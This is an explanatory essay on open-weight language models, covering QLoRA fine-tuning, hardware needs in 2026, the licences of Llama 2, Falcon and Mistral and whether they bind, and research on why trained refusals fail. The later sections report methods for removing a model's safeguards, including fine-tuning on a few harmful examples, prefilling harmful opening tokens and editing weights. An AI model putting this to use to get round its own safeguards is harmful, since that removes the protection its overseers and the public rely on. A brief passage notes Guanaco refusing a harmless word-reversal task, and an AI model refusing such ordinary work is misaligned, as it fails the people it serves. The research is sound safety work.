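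QLoRA also improves on the rounding method described above. Most weights are close to zero, so 16 evenly spaced values waste precision on rare large weights. Dettmers and colleagues placed the values closer together near zero, so that each stands for about the same number of weights. They also rounded the scales, which saved about 3 GB on the largest model. When memory briefly ran out, the program moved some of the optimiser's data to the computer's main memory.

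The extra rounding did not seem to hurt performance. Across eight combinations of model size and training data, QLoRA models averaged 53.1% on the academic exam MMLU, compared with 53.0% for models with 16-bit LoRA. For models of up to 3 billion weights, QLoRA also matched ordinary fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues lacked the resources to make the same comparison at 33 or 65 billion weights, so they did not establish that QLoRA matches ordinary fine-tuning at those sizes.

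QLoRA's developers used it to make the Guanaco chatbots, which they trained on about 9,000 conversations from a volunteer project that had banned the use of GPT models. Training took 24 hours on one professional graphics card for the 65-billion-weight version, and less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory for the 33-billion-weight version.

GPT-4 rated the largest Guanaco at 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the same 80 questions used for Alpaca. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first. The score was 101.9% in one order and 96.7% in the other. GPT-4's rankings also differed from those of human judges, who placed the smallest Guanaco third of eight models, while GPT-4 placed it last. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher. Dettmers and colleagues themselves concluded that chatbot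 benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" includes examples of Guanaco's mistakes. Asked how much Lee earned by mowing 16 lawns at $33 each and receiving three $10 tips, Guanaco answered $582, then worked through the sum and got the correct $558. It also refused, for no apparent reason, to reverse the words in a harmless sentence. On MMLU, the largest Guanaco scored 62.2%, slightly below the untuned LLaMA's 63.4%. As with Alpaca, fine-tuning had changed the model's style of answering more than its knowledge.

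Even so, a person with one good gaming graphics card could now fine-tune a 33-billion-weight model overnight. Dettmers and colleagues estimated that a phone could fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 3 million tokens while charging. They acknowledged that people could abuse fine-tuning, but thought wider access was better than leaving the technology to large companies that did not release their models for others to examine.

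### What runs at home in 2026

The memory rule still gives a good first estimate of what a device can run. Google's Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, from small phone models to one with 31 billion weights, according to Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. At 4 bits, the 12-billion-weight version needs about 6 GB, which suits an ordinary laptop, and the 31-billion-weight version needs 15.5 GB, which fits on a good graphics card. Other models of this class include Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which both appear in *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*, published in November 2026 by the hardware seller GPU Partner.

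Some newer models fit on smaller machines than their size suggests. One of Alibaba's Qwen 4 models has 57 billion weights, but 20 billion of them are in a lookup table that can stay on a solid-state drive. *Alibaba's latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the remaining 37 billion need 18.5 GB at 4 bits and that the model runs with 21 to 25 GB of memory in total. The developer Edge0 (2026) runs a model with 145 billion weights on a laptop at more than 80 tokens a second, using at most 29 GB of memory. At 4 bits the model would need 72.5 GB, so Edge0 must either round its weights much more coarsely or keep part of the model out of memory.

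Models that fit on home hardware trail the best closed models. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for one top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, matched the best results from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, but by July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%.

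The gap in everyday use is probably wider. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that open-weight models in general were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Pateder expects that after small models match a closed model on benchmarks, they will take another 6 to 12 months to match it in real work. But he doubts that most people would notice the difference when planning a dinner or asking a question about a car.

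The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier, but they are far too large for a home computer. They trailed the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months on hacking tasks in October 2026.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits they take up at least 1.4 TB, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming card. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model: its weights are divided into many groups, and it uses only some of them, 104 billion weights in total, for each token. This greatly reduces calculation but not storage by much, because the next token may need different groups.

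All of those weights are kept in fast memory because reading them from a drive would be slow. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion weights used for each token take up 52 GB, which a solid-state drive that reads 10 GB a second would take about five seconds to read. The data-centre chips that AMD recommends for Kimi K3 can each read 8 TB a second from their own memory, and a server with eight of them has about 2,300 GiB of that memory, enough for the whole model.

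People have found ways to run large models on less hardware, but with drawbacks. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5 TB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory, but slowly. Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion weights, using a single gaming card, a server processor and 468 GiB of main memory, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). The model wrote the code for an animated drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at 79 tokens a second, but it took more than three minutes to start answering when the testers asked it to find three values in a 128,000-token log.

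Renting the hardware is easier than buying it. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older data-centre chips in four machines, at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. According to Northflank, another cloud company, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a service with many users.

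## Mid-2023 onwards: the licences of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and whether they bind

After the LLaMA leak, developers who wanted to publish weights had to decide what conditions to set for users they could not supervise. Meta released Llama 2 under a long custom licence. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi changed the terms for its Falcon models twice in four months. The French start-up Mistral posted a download link and let people use the weights as they liked.

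| Release | Commercial use | Forbidden uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-40B, May 2023 | By permission, normally for 10% of revenue above $1 million | None listed |
| Falcon-40B, from 31 May 2023 | Free | None |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users | A long list, plus improving other language models |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | Free, except for selling access to a shared copy | Four, which TII can change |
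| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Free | None |

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 to people who gave their contact details and accepted its terms. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let them use, change and redistribute the weights free of charge, as long as they passed on a copy of the agreement.

Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission to use Llama 2, and Meta could refuse it for any reason. Meta counted users in the month before the release, so a company that passed the limit later was not affected. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals, and as ironic given Zuckerberg's statement that open source drives innovation because more developers can build with new technology.

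Meta also banned using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except versions of Llama 2. Stanford had trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, and this term ruled out training other models on Llama 2's answers in the same way.

The acceptable use policy prohibited crime, harassment, malware, fraud, disinformation, spam, fake reviews, military uses, espionage and weapons development. Users could not pass off the model's output as written by a human. Some bans were very broad. The ban on risky activities related to "heavy machinery", for example, might cover a chatbot that answers a crane operator's questions. If a user broke any term, Meta could end the licence, and the user then had to delete the model.

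### Falcon

TII's first licence covered six models, the largest with 40 billion weights, and let people use them for free if they earned nothing from them (TII, 2023). Businesses had to apply for permission and, by default, pay 10% of any revenue above $1 million a year that came from the model. The same terms applied to any model trained on Falcon's output, whereas Meta later prohibited such training with its own models' output.

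The royalty lasted less than a month. On 31 May TII moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the legal notices. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". At the time, Falcon-40B ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of language models, ahead of LLaMA.

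In September, TII (2023) went back to custom terms for the much larger Falcon-180B. Companies could build products on the model and run it on their own or rented machines, but needed a separate licence to sell access to a shared copy. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a cloud company could rent out machines on which customers ran their own copies, but could not charge many customers to send requests to one copy that it ran.

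TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) bans only four things: breaking the law, exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings", spreading false information to harm others, and defaming or harassing people. Read literally, the second ban covers harm to any animal, so it would forbid using Falcon for pest control. TII can change the policy at any time and expects users to check its website, so TII could later forbid a use that it allowed when they downloaded the model.

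### Mistral

Mistral released its first model in late September 2023 by tweeting a magnet link, which a torrent program uses to find people sharing a file. LLaMA had leaked through a torrent, and Mistral used the same method for an official release. Nobody had to fill in a form or accept any terms. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) states that the model is under the Apache 2.0 licence and "can be used without restrictions".

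The safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions and answers from Mistral's model. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* drew on these and its own tests, and reported that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and explain how to kill a spouse. The model refused some similar requests. Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had said nothing about safety. He argued that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so at the start.

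After Röttger published his results, Mistral added a statement to its website that described the chat version as a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanism" and invited others to help add guardrails. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* has a similar notice for the base model.

Mistral reported that its model, with 7 billion weights, beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on every benchmark the company tried. Ten weeks after Llama 2's release, anyone who disliked Meta's conditions could switch to a smaller and apparently better model without them. Even a perfectly enforceable use policy does little to prevent misuse when people can download a comparable model without such a policy.

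Many other developers also chose licences without use restrictions, including Alibaba for Qwen, Microsoft for Phi and IBM for Granite. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 61.5% of models on Hugging Face had ordinary open-source licences, while 12.1% had "responsible AI" licences like BLOOM's, which restrict what users may do.

### Whom the terms bind

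To use the Llama 2 licence to stop someone sending spam with the model, Meta would have to discover the spam, show that its terms bind this person, and persuade a court to order something that helps. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examined such claims under US law and concluded that they face "an uphill battle".

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. US courts usually enforce a website's terms if the site displays them clearly, so someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's page probably has a contract with Meta. But people regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. Meta tried to address this by stating that anyone who uses Llama 2 accepts the agreement, and TII required anyone who redistributed Falcon-180B to include TII's restrictions in their own licence. If someone redistributes a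 model without the terms, the developer may have a claim against that person, but the next recipient has not agreed to anything.

Developers often leave out a model's restrictive licence terms when they build it into an application, which is known as licence drift. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by giving the application a permissive licence.

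*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same drift on Hugging Face itself, where people fine-tune and republish each other's models. The original model often had one of Meta's or Google's custom licences, while versions derived from it had more permissive ones. The study concludes that commercial and social pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. That may be right, but the study examined licences, not motives, and developers who had never read the original terms would produce the same pattern.

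Licence drift is also different from misuse. A developer who wrongly labels a Llama model "Apache 2.0" may never do anything Meta's use policy forbids. But people who download the relabelled model have no reason to think the policy exists.

### How a developer would notice a breach

In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its hosted model to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta, by contrast, cannot see how people use downloaded copies of Llama, so its use policy gives an email address for reporting violations.

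Outsiders can easily spot some breaches. A company that builds a product on a model may advertise it, and researchers who train one model on another's output often publish the data. But a person who uses Llama to write spam on a home computer leaves little evidence connecting the messages to the model.

The licences of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion forbid harassment, but people have widely used it to make fake sexual images of real people. Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a model developer over this well-known misuse. San Francisco's city attorney, however, sued the owners of websites that used open models to make such images.

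### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open-source licences normally depend on copyright. The owner of a program can forbid copying, and can therefore allow it on conditions. If someone breaks those conditions, the owner can sue for infringement even without a contract between them. Copyright in the weights would thus let Meta act against people who got Llama 2 from a third party.

Henderson and Lemley think weights probably have no copyright. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work, and has refused to register images that a machine made from a person's prompt. Developers choose the training data and method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

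Copyright protects compiled software, even though people can't read its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley argue that this protection doesn't carry over to weights, because a compiler only translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law can protect a creative selection of material that belongs to others, but gathering whatever is available on the internet involves little creativity. The developer would also have to show that the model is substantially similar to the dataset, which is rarely true.

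A more inventive strategy would be to make the model memorise text the developer owns, so that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. The developer would then have to argue in court that models contain copies of their training data. AI companies have good reason to avoid that argument, because authors and publishers are making it against them.

Copyright probably does protect the program that runs a model, but this gives the developer little control over the model, because other programs can run it. Karpathy's short C program and llama.cpp both run Meta's models without Meta's code.

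No court had settled whether copyright protects model weights when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Meta had relied on copyright in its takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA, but it gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. If copyright does not protect weights, the conditions in Apache 2.0 are also weak, although Mistral loses little because it set few conditions.

### Suing for breach of contract

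If copyright did not protect the weights, Meta could still sue someone who had clicked "I Accept" for breach of contract. But US copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some contract claims under state law. This stops companies from using contracts to create a kind of copyright in material that the law leaves free to copy.

US courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the terms on a software package, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying through a contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled on similar grounds against the social network X, which had tried to stop a company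 from collecting its users' public posts. Any dispute over Llama 2's licence must also be heard in California.

Meta's ban on improving other models with Llama's output was especially vulnerable because it restricted the reuse of text that Meta did not own and limited competition. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers to begin the names of models they derived from it with "Llama".

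Bans on harmful conduct have a better chance of being enforced. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects their privacy and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley expect some courts to uphold some narrow, specific rules of this kind.

### What a court could order

Even if Meta won in court, it might gain little. The licence requires a user who breaks it to delete the model, but nobody can check whether they have deleted every copy. A court could award damages, but Meta gives Llama away and would struggle to prove how much a spammer had cost it. TII would have found it easier to prove its loss under its first Falcon licence, because it could have claimed the unpaid royalty.

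Other US laws give a developer little help against someone who removes a model's refusals. The Copyright Office does not consider bypassing a model's safeguards to be breaking a digital lock. A 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the main anti-hacking law to people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, and someone who has downloaded the weights already has lawful access to the whole model.

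AI companies also have reasons not to sue. Many train on text from websites whose terms may forbid it. Winning a case over its own terms could strengthen those websites' claims against an AI company, and losing could make such terms harder for everyone to enforce. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a use policy.

### Llama and the Chinese military

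In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used a 13-billion-weight version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They had described the tool in a paper that June.

Meta's licences for LLaMA and Llama 2 banned military use. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

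The breach became known because the researchers published their work. Meta could condemn the breach but had no practical way to stop it, since a California court's judgment would have little force against a Chinese military institute. It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was, as Reuters could not confirm its abilities and the researchers had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records.

A few days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors. It could make this exception to its own ban on military use because it had written the licence.

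### What licences do to large companies

Even unenforceable terms may influence companies that want to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. A large company has lawyers who read licences, a reputation to protect and assets that a court can reach.

The commercial clauses cover companies that the developers can easily identify. Few businesses have 700 million monthly users, and Meta knows who they are. A cloud company that sold access to Falcon-180B would have to advertise the service, so TII could find it on the company's website. The developers also have a financial reason to enforce these clauses, which they usually lack when a stranger uses their model for harassment. The clauses therefore probably protect developers' businesses better than the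 use policies protect the public.

Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users from removing or bypassing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers who want to test them. Henderson and Lemley warn that such a clause may deter honest researchers without stopping criminals.

Henderson and Lemley also advise policymakers not to rely on use policies. In 2024 a US government agency asked whether open models could harm people's rights and safety, and Meta cited Llama 2's use policy in its reply. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws against the harmful uses, which would apply whether or not the user had accepted a licence. They concede that such laws would leave some gaps, because the US constitution protects some hateful or false speech that a company could forbid in a contract.

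### The three developers in 2026

Meta kept the 700-million-user limit and a use policy in its Llama 3.2 licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) continued this approach. But in April 2026, Meta launched a model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights.

Mistral later released some models under more restrictive licences than Apache 2.0. In 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* listed most of its smaller models under Apache 2.0, but Mistral Large was under a research licence, and companies had to pay to use it commercially. Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, and in October 2026 it published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The company's stated policy in 2025 was to leave its open-weight models "not tuned for safety" so that users could set up moderation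 to suit their purposes.

Mistral also benefits from other developers' open releases. Its *Models Overview* lists Zhipu's GLM 5.2 among the models on Mistral's service. If GLM 5.2 had terms like Falcon-180B's, Mistral would have needed a separate licence to offer it.

TII has mostly kept using its own licences. For Falcon 2, in May 2024, it used a modified version of Apache 2.0. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 repeats the four bans from Falcon-180B. In January 2026 it released the weights of Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model, again under a Falcon licence.

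## From October 2023: why trained refusals do not survive further training

Licences could do little to stop people who meant to break them, but every copy of Llama 2's chat version also came with trained refusals. Within three months of the model's release, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples removed most of these refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened them.

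### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta did not filter toxic text out of Llama 2's original training data, so the model's refusals had to come from later training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Llama 2* that about 0.2% of the documents were probably toxic. They kept these documents partly because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it, and partly because filters can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. They also found that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

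Meta began by asking trained annotators to write requests that might produce an unsafe answer, along with the answer the model should give instead. It fine-tuned the model to imitate these answers. After a few thousand examples, the model was often writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so Meta had annotators compare several of the model's answers to a risky request and pick the safest. Meta used their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers for safety. It then adjusted Llama 2-Chat to write answers that scored higher.

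Meta also put instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky requests and collected the safer answers that resulted. It then trained the model to give those answers without the instructions.

When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote one from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The final version refused and explained why such emails are wrong. More than 350 people tried to provoke bad answers, and Meta used what they found for further training. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-weight model. Meta held back a 34-billion-weight version because it had not had enough time to test it.

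There were reasons to expect this training to last. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had tuned the models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, and to "diminish any capabilities they might have offered" there. If the training had reduced those capabilities, someone who wanted to misuse the model would have had to teach it the subject again. Meta had also used about 100,000 safety examples in the reinforcement stage alone, and it was not obvious that a few new examples could undo their effect.

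But the safety tests that Touvron and colleagues described all involved sending prompts to the model as Meta had trained it. None measured how the model behaved after someone else changed its weights, although Meta's guide suggested that developers fine-tune the model for their own products.

### How few examples it took

Qi and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

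| Fine-tuning examples | Llama 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 50 harmful | 0.3% → 80.3% | 1.8% → 87.0% |
| 100 harmful | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Harmless, first collection | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Harmless, second collection | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions in different tests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

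None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had not memorised the answers. A few examples of compliance made them comply with many other kinds of requests. Even ten harmless conversations that encouraged obedience raised the compliance rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and as high as 72.1% for Llama 2-Chat.

These figures measure whether the models complied with harmful requests more than how dangerous their answers were. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the policies and fulfilled the request, but nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked.

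### Losing refusals by accident

The harmless collections contained ordinary requests and helpful answers, the kind of data a business might use to improve a chatbot. Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training on them made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, and training a model only to be helpful may push it to answer everything. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

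Someone who fine-tunes a model this way may not notice that its refusals have weakened. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a developer who builds a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training and does not test the model's safety again. Adding 500 refusal examples to the harmless data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

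Newer models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on medical questions substantially weakened its refusals. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. A modified method preserved the refusals much better but made the model slightly worse at the medical task.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several existing medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, while UltraMedical had become safer. A careful developer can apparently avoid losing safety, but has to work at it and test the result.

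### The first few words

The leading explanation for why such small changes undo so much training is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A second team led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University made this argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024).

Because a model writes one token at a time, the chance of a harmful answer is a product:

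chance of a harmful answer = chance of starting it × chance of continuing once started

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.8. The probability that it does both is 0.4. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, the combined probability falls to 0.0008 and the model looks safe. But later training can bring the harmful answers back just by raising the first probability again.

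Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues found that these openings made even a base model, which has had no safety training, look safe. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%, because the model had learned from ordinary English text how such a sentence continues.

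When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2-Chat went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time. They also compared chat models' next-token probabilities with those of their base models throughout a set of harmful answers, and found that they differed much more in the first few tokens than later on.

The training methods make this shortcut easy to take. Human annotators do not naturally write answers that begin with instructions for a bomb and then switch to a refusal, so the model gets no examples of stopping halfway. In the later stage, the reward model scores only what Llama 2-Chat writes. Once the chat model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful beginning, so it almost never gets a low score for continuing one.

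Two later papers, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), trace the problem to a training signal that is weaker for the later tokens of an answer. After "I cannot fulfil", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so the later tokens produce little error and training changes the weights only slightly in response to them.

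The same imbalance helps explain why refusals disappear so quickly. A chat model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so fine-tuning on such answers produces the largest errors and corrections at the first few tokens. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, six updates to the weights raised Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

If this explanation is right, protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a method that strongly limits changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and limits later ones much less. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuned to summarise conversations, the protected model did almost as well at the task as the ordinarily fine-tuned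 one, and gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time instead of 23.4%. It scored about four points lower on a set of maths problems. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, but someone who fine-tunes their own copy can leave it out.

### How far the explanation goes

Openings do not decide everything. Meta's testers reported that early versions of Llama 2-Chat sometimes called a topic inappropriate and then explained it anyway.

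Refusals can be trained to hold beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. When they again supplied five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing the order of training, with the suppression of unsafe text nearly tripling between the 20th and 100th tokens. But Qi and colleagues' model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less so than the original. Deeper refusals protect better against someone who can only write prompts than against someone who can retrain the model.

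In a rival explanation, the weakness comes from the balance of training data. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its original training text, and reversing its later training is easier than doing that training was. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the volume of the original text, which far exceeds that of the safety data. On this account, models with more safety training start out safer but revert faster. This seems to conflict with the advice to make safety training deeper, but both could be true, because "deeper" in that advice refers to how far into an answer the training's effect reaches rather than to the amount of training.

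In audio models, recognising harmful requests appears to be separate from refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The models could still detect that the requests were harmful.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding that safety training changes only a model's style. The experiments behind that conclusion cover selected models and settings, and a refusal mechanism that researchers can locate is only part of a model's safety. *ShallowDefend* nevertheless described current safety training as "known to be shallow" in October 2026.

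### The safety gap

If refusals leave a model's knowledge in place, a test of the intact model tells a developer little about what the same model can do after someone removes them. In July 2025, the safety research organisation FAR.AI released software that measures the difference. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers:

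effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after someone removes the model's refusals.

A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the test questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% without changing the model's knowledge of weapons, the score rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63, and the fine-tuned model is 19 times as dangerous by this measure.

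Dombrowski and colleagues used two measures because publishing dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be risky. The multiple-choice questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also uses only the probabilities a model gives to the four options, so it can mark an answer even from a model that would have refused.

Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

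The gap therefore grew with size. At 5% compliance, accuracy of 55% and 85% gives scores of 0.03 and 0.04, so the smallest and largest models look almost equally safe. At 95% compliance, the scores are 0.52 and 0.81. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, followed the same trend.

Fine-tuning models to remove refusals also worsened their answers to harmless trivia questions. Quality ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost no loss in quality.

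The product is a rough measure. The score overstates the danger if a model can pass a multiple-choice test but is poor at giving practical help with a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. And a small gap may only mean that the model seldom refused in the first place. For example, when British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 in 2026, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

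The case for testing models both ways is still strong. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no published evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek did so before release.

### Why Llama Guard helps only people who use it

Meta released an external filter, Llama Guard, in December 2023. It is a language model that classifies a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or as belonging to a category of harmful content. Meta (2023) published the model's weights so that others could adapt it, for instance by changing the categories. In its documentation, Meta tells developers to add safeguards of this kind to their products and offers a later version, Llama Guard 3.

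This helps protect an honest business against the accidental loss described above. Suppose a school fine-tunes a chatbot on homework questions and unknowingly weakens its refusals. Llama Guard has its own weights, which the school's training does not change, so it can still catch a dangerous request or answer. It will make some mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the chatbot.

Someone who wants dangerous answers can leave Llama Guard out, as with any external filter for a downloaded model.

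### Closed models break too

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that closed models have the same weakness. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals than of Llama 2-Chat's. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found similar vulnerabilities in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. Attackers can also bypass safeguards without fine-tuning. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers could still do so about half the time with ten attempts.

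But the developer of a closed model can still monitor its users and patch the model for everyone, which Meta could not do for downloaded copies of Llama 2-Chat. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, which gave it a chance to change its service. OpenAI could, for example, add refusal examples to every customer's fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%.

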